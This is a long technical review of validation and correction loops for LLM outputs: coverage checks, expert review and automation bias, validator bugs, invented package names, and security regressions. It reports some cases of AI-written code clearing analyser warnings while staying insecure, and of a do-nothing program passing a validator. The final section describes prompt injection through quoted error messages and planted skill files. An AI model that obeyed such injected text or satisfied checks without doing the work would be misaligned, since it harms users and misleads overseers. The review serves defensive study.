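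The swapped cells had no missing content, so a lack of text to point to can't explain this failure. The prompt asked the model to check the whole table against five long documents at a time, and the model probably didn't compare each cell with its source. The test covered only one 2024 model and a small sample, and newer models may do much better. It is still safer to ask about one cell, one document and one field definition at a time.

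### Coverage checks for structured artefacts

A developer can build the same idea into a validator in several ways. All of them require a list from outside the artefact, and the validator will not detect the omission of an item that isn't on that list.

| Check | Use in Keller's record | List it depends on | Measured example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required answer for each item | The allergy field must contain an allergy, "none reported" or "not discussed" | Every topic that could matter | Chen and colleagues: F1 rose by 2–13 points over a free list |
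| Minimum count | If the transcript mentions two allergies, the field needs at least two entries | A correct count from the source | Masood and Nofal: 5.6% of accepted specifications still wrong, with count and name checks combined |
| Tracing from requirement to element | Each fact in the transcript must point to a field | Every relevant fact in the source | Fox and colleagues: 24.6% of omissions caught at 2.7% false alarms |
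| Independent inventory | Compare the field with the pharmacy's allergy list | The inventory itself | Mondal and colleagues: comparison with the original router file exposed a lost condition |

Requiring an answer for every item works because it forces the model to decide about each one. Chen and colleagues had Qwen models pick the words that satisfied a rule, either by writing a free list or by filling in a JSON form with a field for every word. The form raised the F1 score from 0.21 to 0.30 for the smallest model and from 0.40 to 0.53 for the largest. Asking about one word at a time raised the scores further, to 0.60 and 0.76, so a long form is less accurate than separate questions but needs fewer calls.

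The generator invented a phone number because the field was required. The options "none reported" and "not discussed" avoid this problem. A required field is enough when every source has a value for it. In the data-extraction study, the model given a simple prompt left the title blank for five of the ten documents, an omission any schema checker could have caught.

Counting items is easy, but an output can reach the right count with the wrong items. Tracing items between the source and the output gives more information, especially when done in both directions. For example, a clause-by-clause comparison can reveal a condition dropped from a formal theorem. A trace should also record partial matches, because a safeguard stated without its condition is not missing but can still fail the user. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compared model answers in Bengali and English and found no language difference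 in the main count of omissions, but measures of whether the answers met each requirement showed a deficit in Bengali for two of the three models.

The source of the list matters most. Models can extract a list well from a text they are given. In Fox and colleagues' test, blind extraction recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations, counting only the 27 of 30 fact lists that passed an audit. Models do worse when they have to generate the items without a source text. Chen and colleagues combined ten lists from the same model and still got at most 55% of the acceptable items.

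If a short rule defines the list, the model should write the rule as a program and let the program produce the items. In the word tasks, this gave F1 scores of at least 0.98, compared with 0.26–0.48 when the same models wrote the lists directly. Reasoning had a similar effect, raising GPT-5.1's score from 0.67 to 0.98. But no rule can generate what a particular patient said, so someone has to extract those facts from the transcript or get them from another record. An existing allergy register is better for this than having the generator reread the transcript, since the generator may miss the same sentence again.

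A check that finds a missing fact can produce an unusually helpful error message, such as "The transcript mentions a rash after penicillin, but `allergies` is empty." The message contains the content the generator needs, like the lists of valid commands that worked in the text games. A false alarm should also do less harm than usual, because if the fact is in the transcript, adding it makes the record longer but not wrong. Fox and colleagues measured only detection, so we don't yet know how many omissions such messages would repair.

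## Studies of expert review: what people catch, miss and disagree on

Validators, LLM judges and coverage checks all let some errors through, so most correction loops end with a human reviewer. Reviewers may do any of several tasks, and being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at another.

An expert writes the specification before the correction loop starts. In Mondal and colleagues' router study, GPT-4 could satisfy the no-transit policy only after a person split it into a separate policy for each router. If a request has two meanings, someone has to choose one. Users of the Clarify prototype did this by comparing how two configurations would treat the same route.

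After an output passes the automated checks, an expert can review its meaning. In the Lean audit, an expert did this for a sample of the translations that passed.

An expert also takes over when the loop can't succeed. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) collected 321 advanced mathematics problems and translated 298 into Lean. Mathlib lacked definitions or results needed to translate the other 23. More retries would not have helped, so the team relied on experts to recognise these gaps and postponed the problems.

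Finally, an expert can turn corrections into rules, such as tests that keep checking later versions without the expert. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) gives a small example. A person reported an indexing error that was losing data from an X-ray telescope. The error was in code that people had written and the AI agents relied on. The coding agent fixed it and added a regression test, which will fail if the error returns. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes the same practice for a marketing chatbot. Engineers examine any new version that narrowly fails its tests, and failed versions lead to new test scenarios. Over 38 test runs, the collection grew from 59 scenarios to 133.

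### How many planted errors people find

In the most relevant experiment, Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and roughly the same share of the omissions. If 100 of 1,000 accepted outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of those, 70 wrong outputs remain.

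A message to a patient has no schema or required fields, and a reviewer may find it easier to check a record field by field against its source. The catch rate for configurations, records or formal statements could therefore be quite different.

Review can also work much better than this. *For the record*, a survey of speech technology for clinical notes, cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors, such as a misheard word that makes no sense in its sentence, are probably easier to see than a language model's mistakes, which tend to read smoothly.

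The survey also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that the only way to find a missing precedent or fact is to redo the work. This seems too strong as a general rule, since the physicians found omissions about as often as other errors. An experienced physician knows what a reply to a certain question should contain and can notice a gap without redoing the work. That knowledge doesn't help with facts particular to one case. If Maria Keller's record leaves out the rash she once had after taking penicillin, the reviewer has to go back to the transcript to find the omission.

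For code, the closest planted-error experiments test AI reviewers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used sets of five Python functions with one bug each. Claude found all the textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. When the bugs broke rules that only someone familiar with the business would know, and the reviewers had no specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. People would probably face the same problem, because a reviewer can't recognise a violation of a rule they have never heard of.

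The astrophysics pipeline was tested on 65 planted defects and 69 changes without one. Its checks stopped 64 of the defects, but most got through when the AI reviewer was left out. The reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 other changes, mostly because it considered their tests incomplete. Many of those objections identified real weaknesses.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of it. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each after seeing a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

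| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were wrong more often than a good product's would be, and the radiologists knew they were in a study, so the size of the effect may differ in daily work.

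A validator could cause the same problem. It is nearly always right about form, which builds trust, so reviewers may assume that the content of a "validated" record is also right. We found no direct test of whether such a label makes reviewers less careful. An experiment could give two groups of reviewers the same records, with the same planted errors, and show only one group the validator's result.

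A related experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), tracked the eye movements of people reviewing code, some of which was labelled as written by a language model. The label did not make reviewers less thorough, but it changed what some of them looked for. Reviewers who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors in the labelled code and more problems with its quality. Those who trusted it less expected logical errors that unit tests would miss. A "validated" label could also change what reviewers look for, but it conveys approval, whereas "written by a language model" may sound like a warning.

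A Portuguese government programme already uses a label much like "validated". *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps officials review about 80,000 claims for energy-saving home improvements. GPT-4o extracts details such as the invoice total from the applicant's documents, and the system compares them with the form. It marks a field "No Verification Needed" if the values match and "Manual Check" if they don't.

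The study didn't test whether the first label made officials miss errors. Appeals against decisions fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the system was introduced, which is encouraging. But applicants have no reason to appeal when an official wrongly approves their claim, so the appeal rate doesn't capture the wrongful approvals that automation bias would cause here.

The same team built a tool that summarises companies' funding applications. Summaries that reviewers wrote without AI help had a similarity of 0.77 to the model's summaries, on a scale where 1 means the same. With the tool, the similarity rose to 0.99. Marques and colleagues regard this as an improvement in consistency. It may also mean that reviewers mostly kept the model's text, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the summary was right. A team that wants an independent opinion has to get it before the reviewer sees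 the model's answer.

Some reviewers instead lost confidence in the claims system after minor errors or false alarms. Reviewers who stop using such a tool also miss its correct warnings.

Adding an explanation to the output doesn't reliably stop people from accepting wrong answers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a fact-checking study in which explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Making people think before they accept a recommendation reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. A validator's message could also state what wasn't checked, for example "format correct, content not compared with the email", but nobody seems to have tested whether that helps.

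### When experts disagree

Human reviewers can disagree about whether a translation is faithful, although studies of faithfulness usually treat their judgement as the right answer. In the Lean audit by Zhang and colleagues, three reviewers graded 59 translations by the system Aristotle without seeing the judges' scores. Each pair of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of them.

The reviewers were less consistent on difficult cases than this range suggests. On 69 translations, mostly from a different system, that an LLM judge had rejected, pairs of reviewers agreed 70–75% of the time. Much of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.12 to 0.27.

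The reviewers didn't differ simply because some were stricter than others. The table shows how many translations each of them accepted as faithful.

| Reviewer | Agent's translations that the judges had rejected | Aristotle's translations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2 | 22 of 67 (33%) | 36 of 58 (62%) |
| Reviewer 3 | 18 of 67 (27%) | 51 of 59 (86%) |
| Reviewer 4 | 8 of 62 (13%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |

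Reviewer 2 was the most lenient on one set and the strictest on the other, so adjusting each person's scores up or down would not have removed the disagreement.

Some disagreements were about the scoring rules. One exercise asks for a proof that a certain map is an injective homomorphism, meaning that it preserves multiplication and never sends two inputs to the same output. The Lean translation states only that the map is injective, because Mathlib's definition of the map already guarantees that it preserves multiplication. The translation is complete only if a property guaranteed by a definition counts as stated. The reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6 out of 10, where 9 or more counted as faithful. Another translation didn't compile. Two reviewers gave it 0, as the instructions required, and the third gave it 10 because the mathematics looked right.

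Others were plain mistakes. Lean later showed that at least three translations accepted by a majority were unfaithful. One was the theorem that covered only absolutely convergent series. Another lacked the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false, and a third required a match between two structures that no group could satisfy.

Correcting these three labels hardly changes the audit's overall figures. The rule for combining the reviewers' scores has a larger effect. A majority of reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 Aristotle translations that the judges had accepted, or 96%. All three reviewers scored 44 of the 46, and they unanimously accepted only 32 of those, or 73%.

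Human labels also limit how precisely a study can measure an automated checker, because a perfect checker would appear to make mistakes wherever the labels are wrong. In the Aristotle sample, the LLM judges and the compiler together matched the majority about as often as the two most similar reviewers matched each other, so a better judge would not reliably score higher against these labels.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had two people label the behaviour of AI agents on three questions. On one question, they agreed on only 65% of cases before discussing their differences. The paper gives no firm ranking of the automated evaluators on that question, because leaving out the labels settled by discussion changed the ranking. The rankings on the other two questions did not change. The original labels are public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

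Documents written by professionals can also be poor references for grading. The clinicians' reference notes that Fox and colleagues rejected averaged 10.7 material discrepancies with the transcript in one collection and 7.1 in another. In the first collection, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts. Not all of these omissions were mistakes, since a short note can leave out some facts for good reason, but an AI note that included such a fact could still lose marks.

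Written criteria can make experts more consistent. Two clinicians used Fox and colleagues' written scale to grade the severity of 32 errors, split between them. Their grades matched the study's for 25 errors and differed by one grade for the other seven. For faithfulness, a team can also use a formal check such as Lean for any question the check can settle.

### Codes from people, structure from a model

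One way to limit errors is to give the model only the work that a validator can check well. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Development of a FHIR-based Korean IPS Data Pipeline and User-Centered UI Design* with the International Patient Summary, a short health record that doctors abroad can read. Korea's My Health Record app exports data in FHIR format, but its structure and often its clinical codes differ from the summary's.

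The researchers compared the two formats and wrote conversion rules into four prompts. ChatGPT-4o then rearranged the records, for example by removing copies of the patient's details nested inside other entries. The Korean records use EDI codes for medical procedures, but the summary requires codes from SNOMED CT, an international system. A researcher looked up each SNOMED CT code in an official conversion table and entered it by hand, so the model did not guess any procedure codes.

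This manual work was especially important for procedures, because the prompt instructed the model to label a code as SNOMED CT if the source named no coding system. A Korean code with that label would have the right structure but the wrong meaning. The prompt's list of fields to keep also left out the procedure date, which the summary requires, and the researchers added it by hand.

A public FHIR server then checked the records' structure against the basic FHIR rules, not the stricter ones for patient summaries. The researchers ignored errors about links to records that the server didn't hold. They also opened the records in a viewer called SMART FRED to see whether the fields and codes displayed correctly. Neither check could show that a code matched what had happened to the patient.

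The data came from three of the researchers, and only one had hospital records available. The study therefore shows that people and the model can divide the work this way, but not how often either makes mistakes. Official tables already link 10,990 EDI codes and 14,402 Korean diagnosis codes to SNOMED CT, so a larger system could automate much of the lookup and leave people only the codes without a clear match.

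### Where to spend an expert's time

Full review takes a lot of time. According to *For the record*, clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that rate, editing 1,000 notes would take 75 hours.

Review can take more time than the draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, which suggests that physicians may take longer to edit an AI draft than to write the reply themselves. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied a New York health system that generated drafts for every patient message, including the 80% that got no reply. The 75 clinicians in the study used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the unnecessary ones added to their reading. The easiest improvement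 there would be to stop generating unnecessary drafts.

In software, people already review a smaller share of automated work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who showed the strongest signs of AI automation, another person formally reviewed fewer than 30% of changes. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell over time.

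Random sampling is the best way to measure quality. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an expert found 67 of 70 accepted Lean translations faithful, which gave an estimate of 96%, with a margin of error from 88% to 98.5%. But reviewers can catch errors only in the outputs they sample, so a team that reviews 5% of its records at random will see about 5% of the errors.

*Routing by run length* sends an expert the outputs that took the most attempts. In the Lean agent's logs, runs of ten or more steps produced about 27% of the translations that compiled, but about 42% of those that the judges rejected. As a rough estimate, an expert would therefore see about one and a half times as many suspected errors as in a random sample, for the same amount of reading. But most suspected errors came from shorter runs.

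Model judgments can help select difficult cases for human review. In *ProofLoom* (2026), a human expert and an LLM reviewer independently grade each formal translation from 1 to 7. If they agree, the expert's grade stands. If they differ, a second expert reads both assessments and decides. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had six models judge whether sources supported the claims that cited them, and a person settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed. Each model matched the person's verdict on factual support in only 43–67% of those cases, so no single model could have settled them reliably.

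Sending a person only the cases on which reviewers disagree misses errors that all the reviewers share. Of 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted in the Lean study, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 17. With these two models as reviewers, this method would have sent a person almost none of the translations that GPT-5.2 had wrongly accepted. Checking a small random sample of the cases on which the models agree would at least show how common such errors are.

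Comparing fields with source documents directs attention more precisely. In the Portuguese claims system, a test on 200 applications suggested that officials could skip 76% of the individual field checks. Their productivity rose by only 20.1%, partly because checking fields is just one part of their work. Processing an application cost €0.09 and took 90 seconds on average. About 10% of documents were in unsupported formats, and the system flagged those for officials to check by hand.

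*Small local checks* divide one large judgement into several easier ones. An expert can compare the date, time and access needs in Keller's record with her email one at a time, instead of judging whether the whole record "looks right". Zhang, Foster and Sedoc study when this works mathematically, without human participants. More checks make it harder for a wrong output to pass, but they also give the reviewer more chances to reject a correct one by mistake. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a correct output passes five checks 90% of the time but twenty checks only 67% of the time.

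The checks must also be likely to find the error. If a conference schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, checking five at random finds the problem only 25% of the time. Some mathematical tasks have better tests. A well-known random test for matrix multiplication detects a wrong product at least half the time, so five independent tests miss it at most once in 32 cases. If a record is short, the reviewer can check every field.

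Experiments with people are less encouraging than the theory. In one cited by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' opinions on individual steps varied widely, and their combined verdict was unreliable. Local checks therefore probably work best when each has a clear answer in the source, such as a date or a dose.

*Double review* takes the most effort. Yuan and colleagues had an independent language model and an expert check the meaning of each Lean statement, then had a second expert do a final review. If two reviewers each caught 30% of errors independently, together they would catch 51% but spend twice the reading time. The real gain is probably smaller, because an error that one expert misses is often hard for the next to see. A second review is most useful when the reviewer hasn't seen the first verdict or has something the first reviewer lacked,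 such as detailed knowledge of Mathlib.

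## Security studies: faulty validators, invented packages and hostile error text

When a validator has a bug, the retry loop pushes the generator towards whatever the faulty validator accepts. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found 28 defects while building and auditing the validators for their own benchmark. The benchmark has 23 tasks, in which AI agents repair scientific software that no longer runs or rebuild industrial programs, such as circuit simulators and accounting systems, from public specifications. Of the 28 defects, 24 made validators reject correct work and two made them accept wrong work. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the model.

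The true split may be less lopsided, because a false rejection shows up as a failed run that someone may investigate, while a false acceptance looks like a success and goes unnoticed.

Some of the validators were impossible to pass by following the specification. Four tolerances were too tight for the prescribed method to meet. In another task, the reference answers included a currency scale factor that the specification never defined, so three models that produced the same figures all failed.

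One of the false acceptances came from a pass mark of 90%. A submission passed with 12 of 13 circuit designs right, even though the checker had proved the thirteenth wrong. The other was in a fluid simulation task, where the validator relied on the submitted program's own report of its accuracy. A 134-line program that simulated nothing passed every check once the team renamed one of its outputs.

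Validators written by a language model made few errors in a different kind of audit. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a separate checking program for each of 4,707 mathematical claims that were meant to be false. A model proposes a counterexample, and the program tests whether it meets the claim's conditions but breaks its conclusion. One of the researchers judged 177 verdicts by hand and found that two of the 101 accepted answers were wrong and two of the 76 rejected answers were right.

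Both mistaken rejections came from errors outside the checking programs. In one, the prompt described the answer format incorrectly. In the other, the claim was true, so the model was right to offer no counterexample. The paper reports no faulty checking programs, but this is hard to reconcile with one of the mistaken acceptances, where the answer did not violate the claim's conclusion.

These results don't show that AI-written validators are better than human-written ones, because Liu and colleagues counted defects found during development, while Zouak and colleagues measured verdicts after filtering. The audited programs came from a group of 2,389 that had each accepted a known counterexample. The other 2,318 had not passed that test, so the 2% error rate may not apply to them. Even for the tested group, a sample of 101 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

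### Testing the validator first

A team can test a validator before any language model uses it:

1. **Run known-good artefacts, which must pass.** These should include unusual ones, such as a booking with `Dr O'Shea`.
2. **Run known-bad artefacts, which must fail.** Good examples are an empty file and copies of a correct record with one planted fault each. Liu and colleagues ran every task without an agent to confirm that the untouched starting files failed.
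3. **Work out some expected answers by hand.** If the reference program also produces the expected answers, its mistakes go unnoticed. One reference for an industrial controller was a cycle late, which the team discovered only because three models produced identical logs that were a cycle earlier.
4. **Solve the test cases by the prescribed method.** This is how the team found the four impossible tolerances.
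5. **Recompute every figure that an artefact reports about itself.**

The clinic's schema checker would fail the second test because it accepts Maria Keller's appointment on the wrong day. The team would know before launch that it needs another check for dates.

Once the loop is running, the team should investigate when several independently written artefacts agree with each other but not with the validator. Agreement doesn't prove the validator wrong. In one case, four models agreed on the same wrong figure, and the reference was right.

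### Packages that don't exist

Most programs use *packages*, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes write code that uses packages that don't exist. The code still parses, and the package names usually look plausible. Since almost anyone can register an unused name, an attacker can collect the names that models invent and publish malware under them. A developer who uses the model's install command then runs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the name *slopsquatting* for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

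In an early test, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those downloads were probably automated.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples by giving 16 models questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and others generated from package descriptions. They compared the package names in the samples with lists from the two languages' package registries. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the names on average, and open models 21.7%.

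Many of these errors were repeatable. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. The same name appeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Repeatable names are the most useful to an attacker, and they also make blind resampling less effective, because a new attempt often contains the same invented package.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

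| | 2024 models (Spracklen and colleagues) | 2026 test (Churilov) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented share of package names | 5.2% for commercial models, 21.7% for open ones | 3.6–5.0% |
| Best model | 3.59% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Worse language | JavaScript | Python |

The lowest rate of invented packages had hardly changed in two years, but the one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer far behind the commercial ones. Its rate of 4.8% was higher than those of the two Claude models and about the same as those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because the studies collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked each model which packages its code needed, whereas Churilov took the names from install commands and import statements. Stronger models have also appeared since, and agents that can look up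 packages may invent fewer.

In earlier versions of the study, Churilov's validator produced false rejections. It used outdated lists and treated some correct import statements as errors, because a Python package and its module can have different names (the PyYAML package is imported as `yaml`). Checking the live registries and correcting such errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of every model. Of 2,282 invented names, only 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

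Rates of invented packages are much higher for small models and less common languages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 36% of its Python packages and 49% of its Rust packages. All eight models tested invented some packages.

A user can also introduce the false package name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models treated a particular nonexistent package as real when asked to use it. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied with an install command, a usage example and a security tip.

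### Which check stops which package

A retry loop can make the danger worse if its validator tries to install whatever packages the code names. When a name is unregistered, the installation fails and the generator tries another, which may be one that an attacker has registered and that installs without an error. Installing a package can run code from it, so the attacker's code may already have run by the time the validator accepts the name. The loop should therefore check names before installing anything.

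| Check | Nobody has registered the name | An attacker has registered the name | The package is real but wrong for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Stops it | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Lookup plus a metadata check | Stops it | Stops some | Lets most through |
| Allow-list of approved packages | Stops it | Stops it, unless someone approved it by mistake | Stops it only if it isn't on the list |
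| Provenance, a signed record of who built the package and from what source | Stops it | Stops it only if the team also lists the publishers it trusts | Lets it through |

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) measured the weakness of checking only whether a package name exists in the registry. Half of the invented names that the paper's system flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a lookup passed them. A classifier that used the name and the registry's data about the package caught them.

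The allow-list and provenance rows are based on how those checks work, not on an experiment. An attacker can sign malware, so a valid signature is weak evidence of safety unless the team knows whose signature to expect. An allow-list is the strongest check in the table, but someone has to review each package before adding it.

A program can also apply such a list while the model writes. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system that monitors package names in this way and aims to eliminate invented ones. Like other forms of constrained decoding, the system may push the model towards a wrong name that is on the list.

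### Code that gets worse with each revision

A model can also remove protections that were already in the code. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) tested this with ten C and Java programs in which analysis tools and experts had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, producing 400 versions. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% within five rounds. This figure must be relative to an early round, since the starting programs had no known vulnerabilities. The average version had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the early rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

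The number of distinct vulnerabilities varied widely with the kind of prompt. Requests for new features led to 158, requests for speed or lower memory use to 124, vague requests to "improve" the code to 67, and requests for better security to 38. In one case, GPT-4o removed a bounds check to make a program faster.

The prompts in this experiment contained no validator messages and asked for a change in every round, whether or not anything was wrong, so the results don't show that error feedback makes code less secure. A loop that stops at the first accepted version avoids many of those rounds. New features also add code, which creates more places for mistakes.

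*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of revision with and without a validator. Without one, the code ended with more vulnerabilities than it started with in 43.7% of 96 GPT-4o runs. The validator was a *static analyser*, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it, and any revision that introduced new warnings was rejected. With the analyser, the share of runs with hidden losses of security, such as a deleted input check that triggers no warning, rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. If these percentages also refer to 96 runs, the increase could be due to chance, but the analyser clearly didn't prevent these losses.

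Because the analyser can't flag deleted code, Chen and colleagues had a program list the protective parts of the code, such as validation functions and permission checks, and reject revisions that removed them. With this check, the existing tests and a limit on the size of each change, hidden losses fell to 2.1%. A language model made the final count, so the exact figures depend on its judgement.

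### Feeding security warnings back

Sending a static analyser's warnings back to the model that wrote the code looks very effective when the same analyser measures the result. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o warnings from two Python analysers, Bandit and Pylint. Within ten rounds, the rate of security issues fell from over 40% to 13%. They also cite an earlier loop by Alrashedy and colleagues that reduced GPT-4's vulnerability rate from 40.2% to 7.4%.

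An example in Blyth and colleagues' paper shows why a cleared warning is weak evidence that the code works. GPT-4o wrote a program that counted the rows in an SQLite table, and Bandit warned that the query inserted the table's name unsafely. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, a standard fix for this kind of warning. But SQLite allows placeholders only for values, not table names, so the new query always fails. Blyth and colleagues count the warning as resolved. The loop also ran tests, which could catch such a mistake.

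Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured security separately from the analysers that supplied the feedback. They used security tests, attacks on the running program or an LLM judge, depending on the benchmark. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on tasks chosen because they tend to trigger warnings.

| Method | Works and has no warnings | Works and is secure | Output tokens, compared with a plain draft |
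|---|---|---|---|
| Plain draft | 10.0% | 52.5% | 1 |
| Self-criticism without an analyser | 26.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 times |
| Repair of the finished program from the analyser's report | 53.9% | 66.2% | 9.8 times |
| Warning given during generation | 57.1% | 64.4% | 1.7 times |

Giving the model an analyser's warnings during generation raised the share of programs that worked and had no warnings by 47 percentage points, but the share that worked and were secure by only 12. Self-criticism did almost as well, so an analyser wasn't needed for much of the gain, although it made the gain far cheaper. An LLM judged whether the programs were secure. Two human experts agreed on only 33 of 50 programs, so some of the LLM's labels are probably wrong too.

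The two other models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family, did not improve significantly with any method. After repairs based on warnings from the analyser Semgrep, the share of the smaller model's programs with warnings fell from 74% to 1.4%, but the share that worked also fell, from 73% to 47%.

A generator that must pass a weak check may satisfy the check without completing the task. On the tasks in the table, Lunghi and colleagues found that 8.6–12.1% of warnings disappeared while the program still worked but remained insecure. These figures are an upper limit on such cases, because they include programs with a separate flaw that the analyser never reported. They also don't establish intent, since an honest but incomplete repair would give the same result.

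False alarms did more damage. One benchmark runs web servers in isolated containers and requires the servers to accept outside connections, a setting that Semgrep flags. The models had instructions in the prompt to put the task first, yet they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which left the server unreachable. They mostly obeyed the false alarms, whereas human developers tend to ignore them after getting too many.

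Static analysers commonly raise false alarms and miss flaws. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) checked 1,080 AI-written code samples by hand and found 61% of them secure. Semgrep rated almost the same share secure, 60%, but only 65% of its reports were correct. CodeQL, a more thorough analyser, was correct in 61% of its reports. If these figures count one verdict per sample, CodeQL was right no more often than a program that calls every sample secure.

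The designs of the four revision studies explain much of their disagreement:

| Study | Request in each round | Measure of security | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | A general improvement | Analysers and manual review | More vulnerabilities in later rounds |
| Chen and colleagues | A further refinement, with or without an analyser to reject bad changes | An analyser, and a language model for hidden losses | Hidden losses remained until the program protected listed elements |
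| Blyth and colleagues | A repair of specific warnings | Mainly the analysers that gave the warnings | Large improvement |
| Lunghi and colleagues | A repair of specific warnings | Separate tests, attacks or an LLM judge | Significant gain for one model on one of three benchmarks |

Feedback reduces vulnerabilities when the warning is real, the model is capable and the repair is local. Swapping an unsafe XML reader for a safe one helped two of the three models in Lunghi and colleagues' tests. Repairs that required restructuring the code often broke the weaker models' programs. A team should therefore forward only warnings with a clear local fix, remove those that conflict with the task, and rerun the functional tests after each repair. Other flaws need separate security tests or expert review. On one benchmark, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs.

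### Error messages that carry someone else's words

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in the data can act as an instruction. Researchers call attacks that exploit this *prompt injection*. Error feedback can enable such attacks because many validators quote the value they reject. If someone types an instruction to the model into a duration field, the resulting "is not a number" error may copy that instruction into the next prompt, beside the request to fix the record.

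Quoting a value from Keller's email adds little risk, because the generator has already received the email. The risk is greater when the validator reads text that the generator has not received. If the booking software rejects a time because the slot is taken, and its error message quotes the note another patient wrote for the existing appointment, that patient's words enter the prompt for Keller's booking. Compiler messages that quote a downloaded package and test reports that include part of a web page create the same problem.

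Published tests of injection through validator messages seem scarce. The closest evidence comes from other text that agents read. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that an attacker can control which packages a coding agent recommends by planting text in a "skill", a file of instructions that the agent loads. Agents are supposed to follow skills, so the same words in an error message might have less effect. But the generator in the loop is explicitly told to act on error messages, and the models in the server test followed a mistaken warning despite a prompt instruction to put the task first. Adding a line to the prompt to ignore instructions inside error messages is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent injection.

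The safest message contains only words that the developer wrote. The validator can return a fixed error code, the field name and a prewritten explanation, such as `E14, duration_minutes: expected a whole number`. It doesn't need to quote the bad value, because the rejected record is already in the prompt. Lunghi and colleagues' cheapest successful method worked partly this way, although they designed it for repair, not defence. Each warning included a rule identifier and prewritten advice, and the prompt held at most two warnings.

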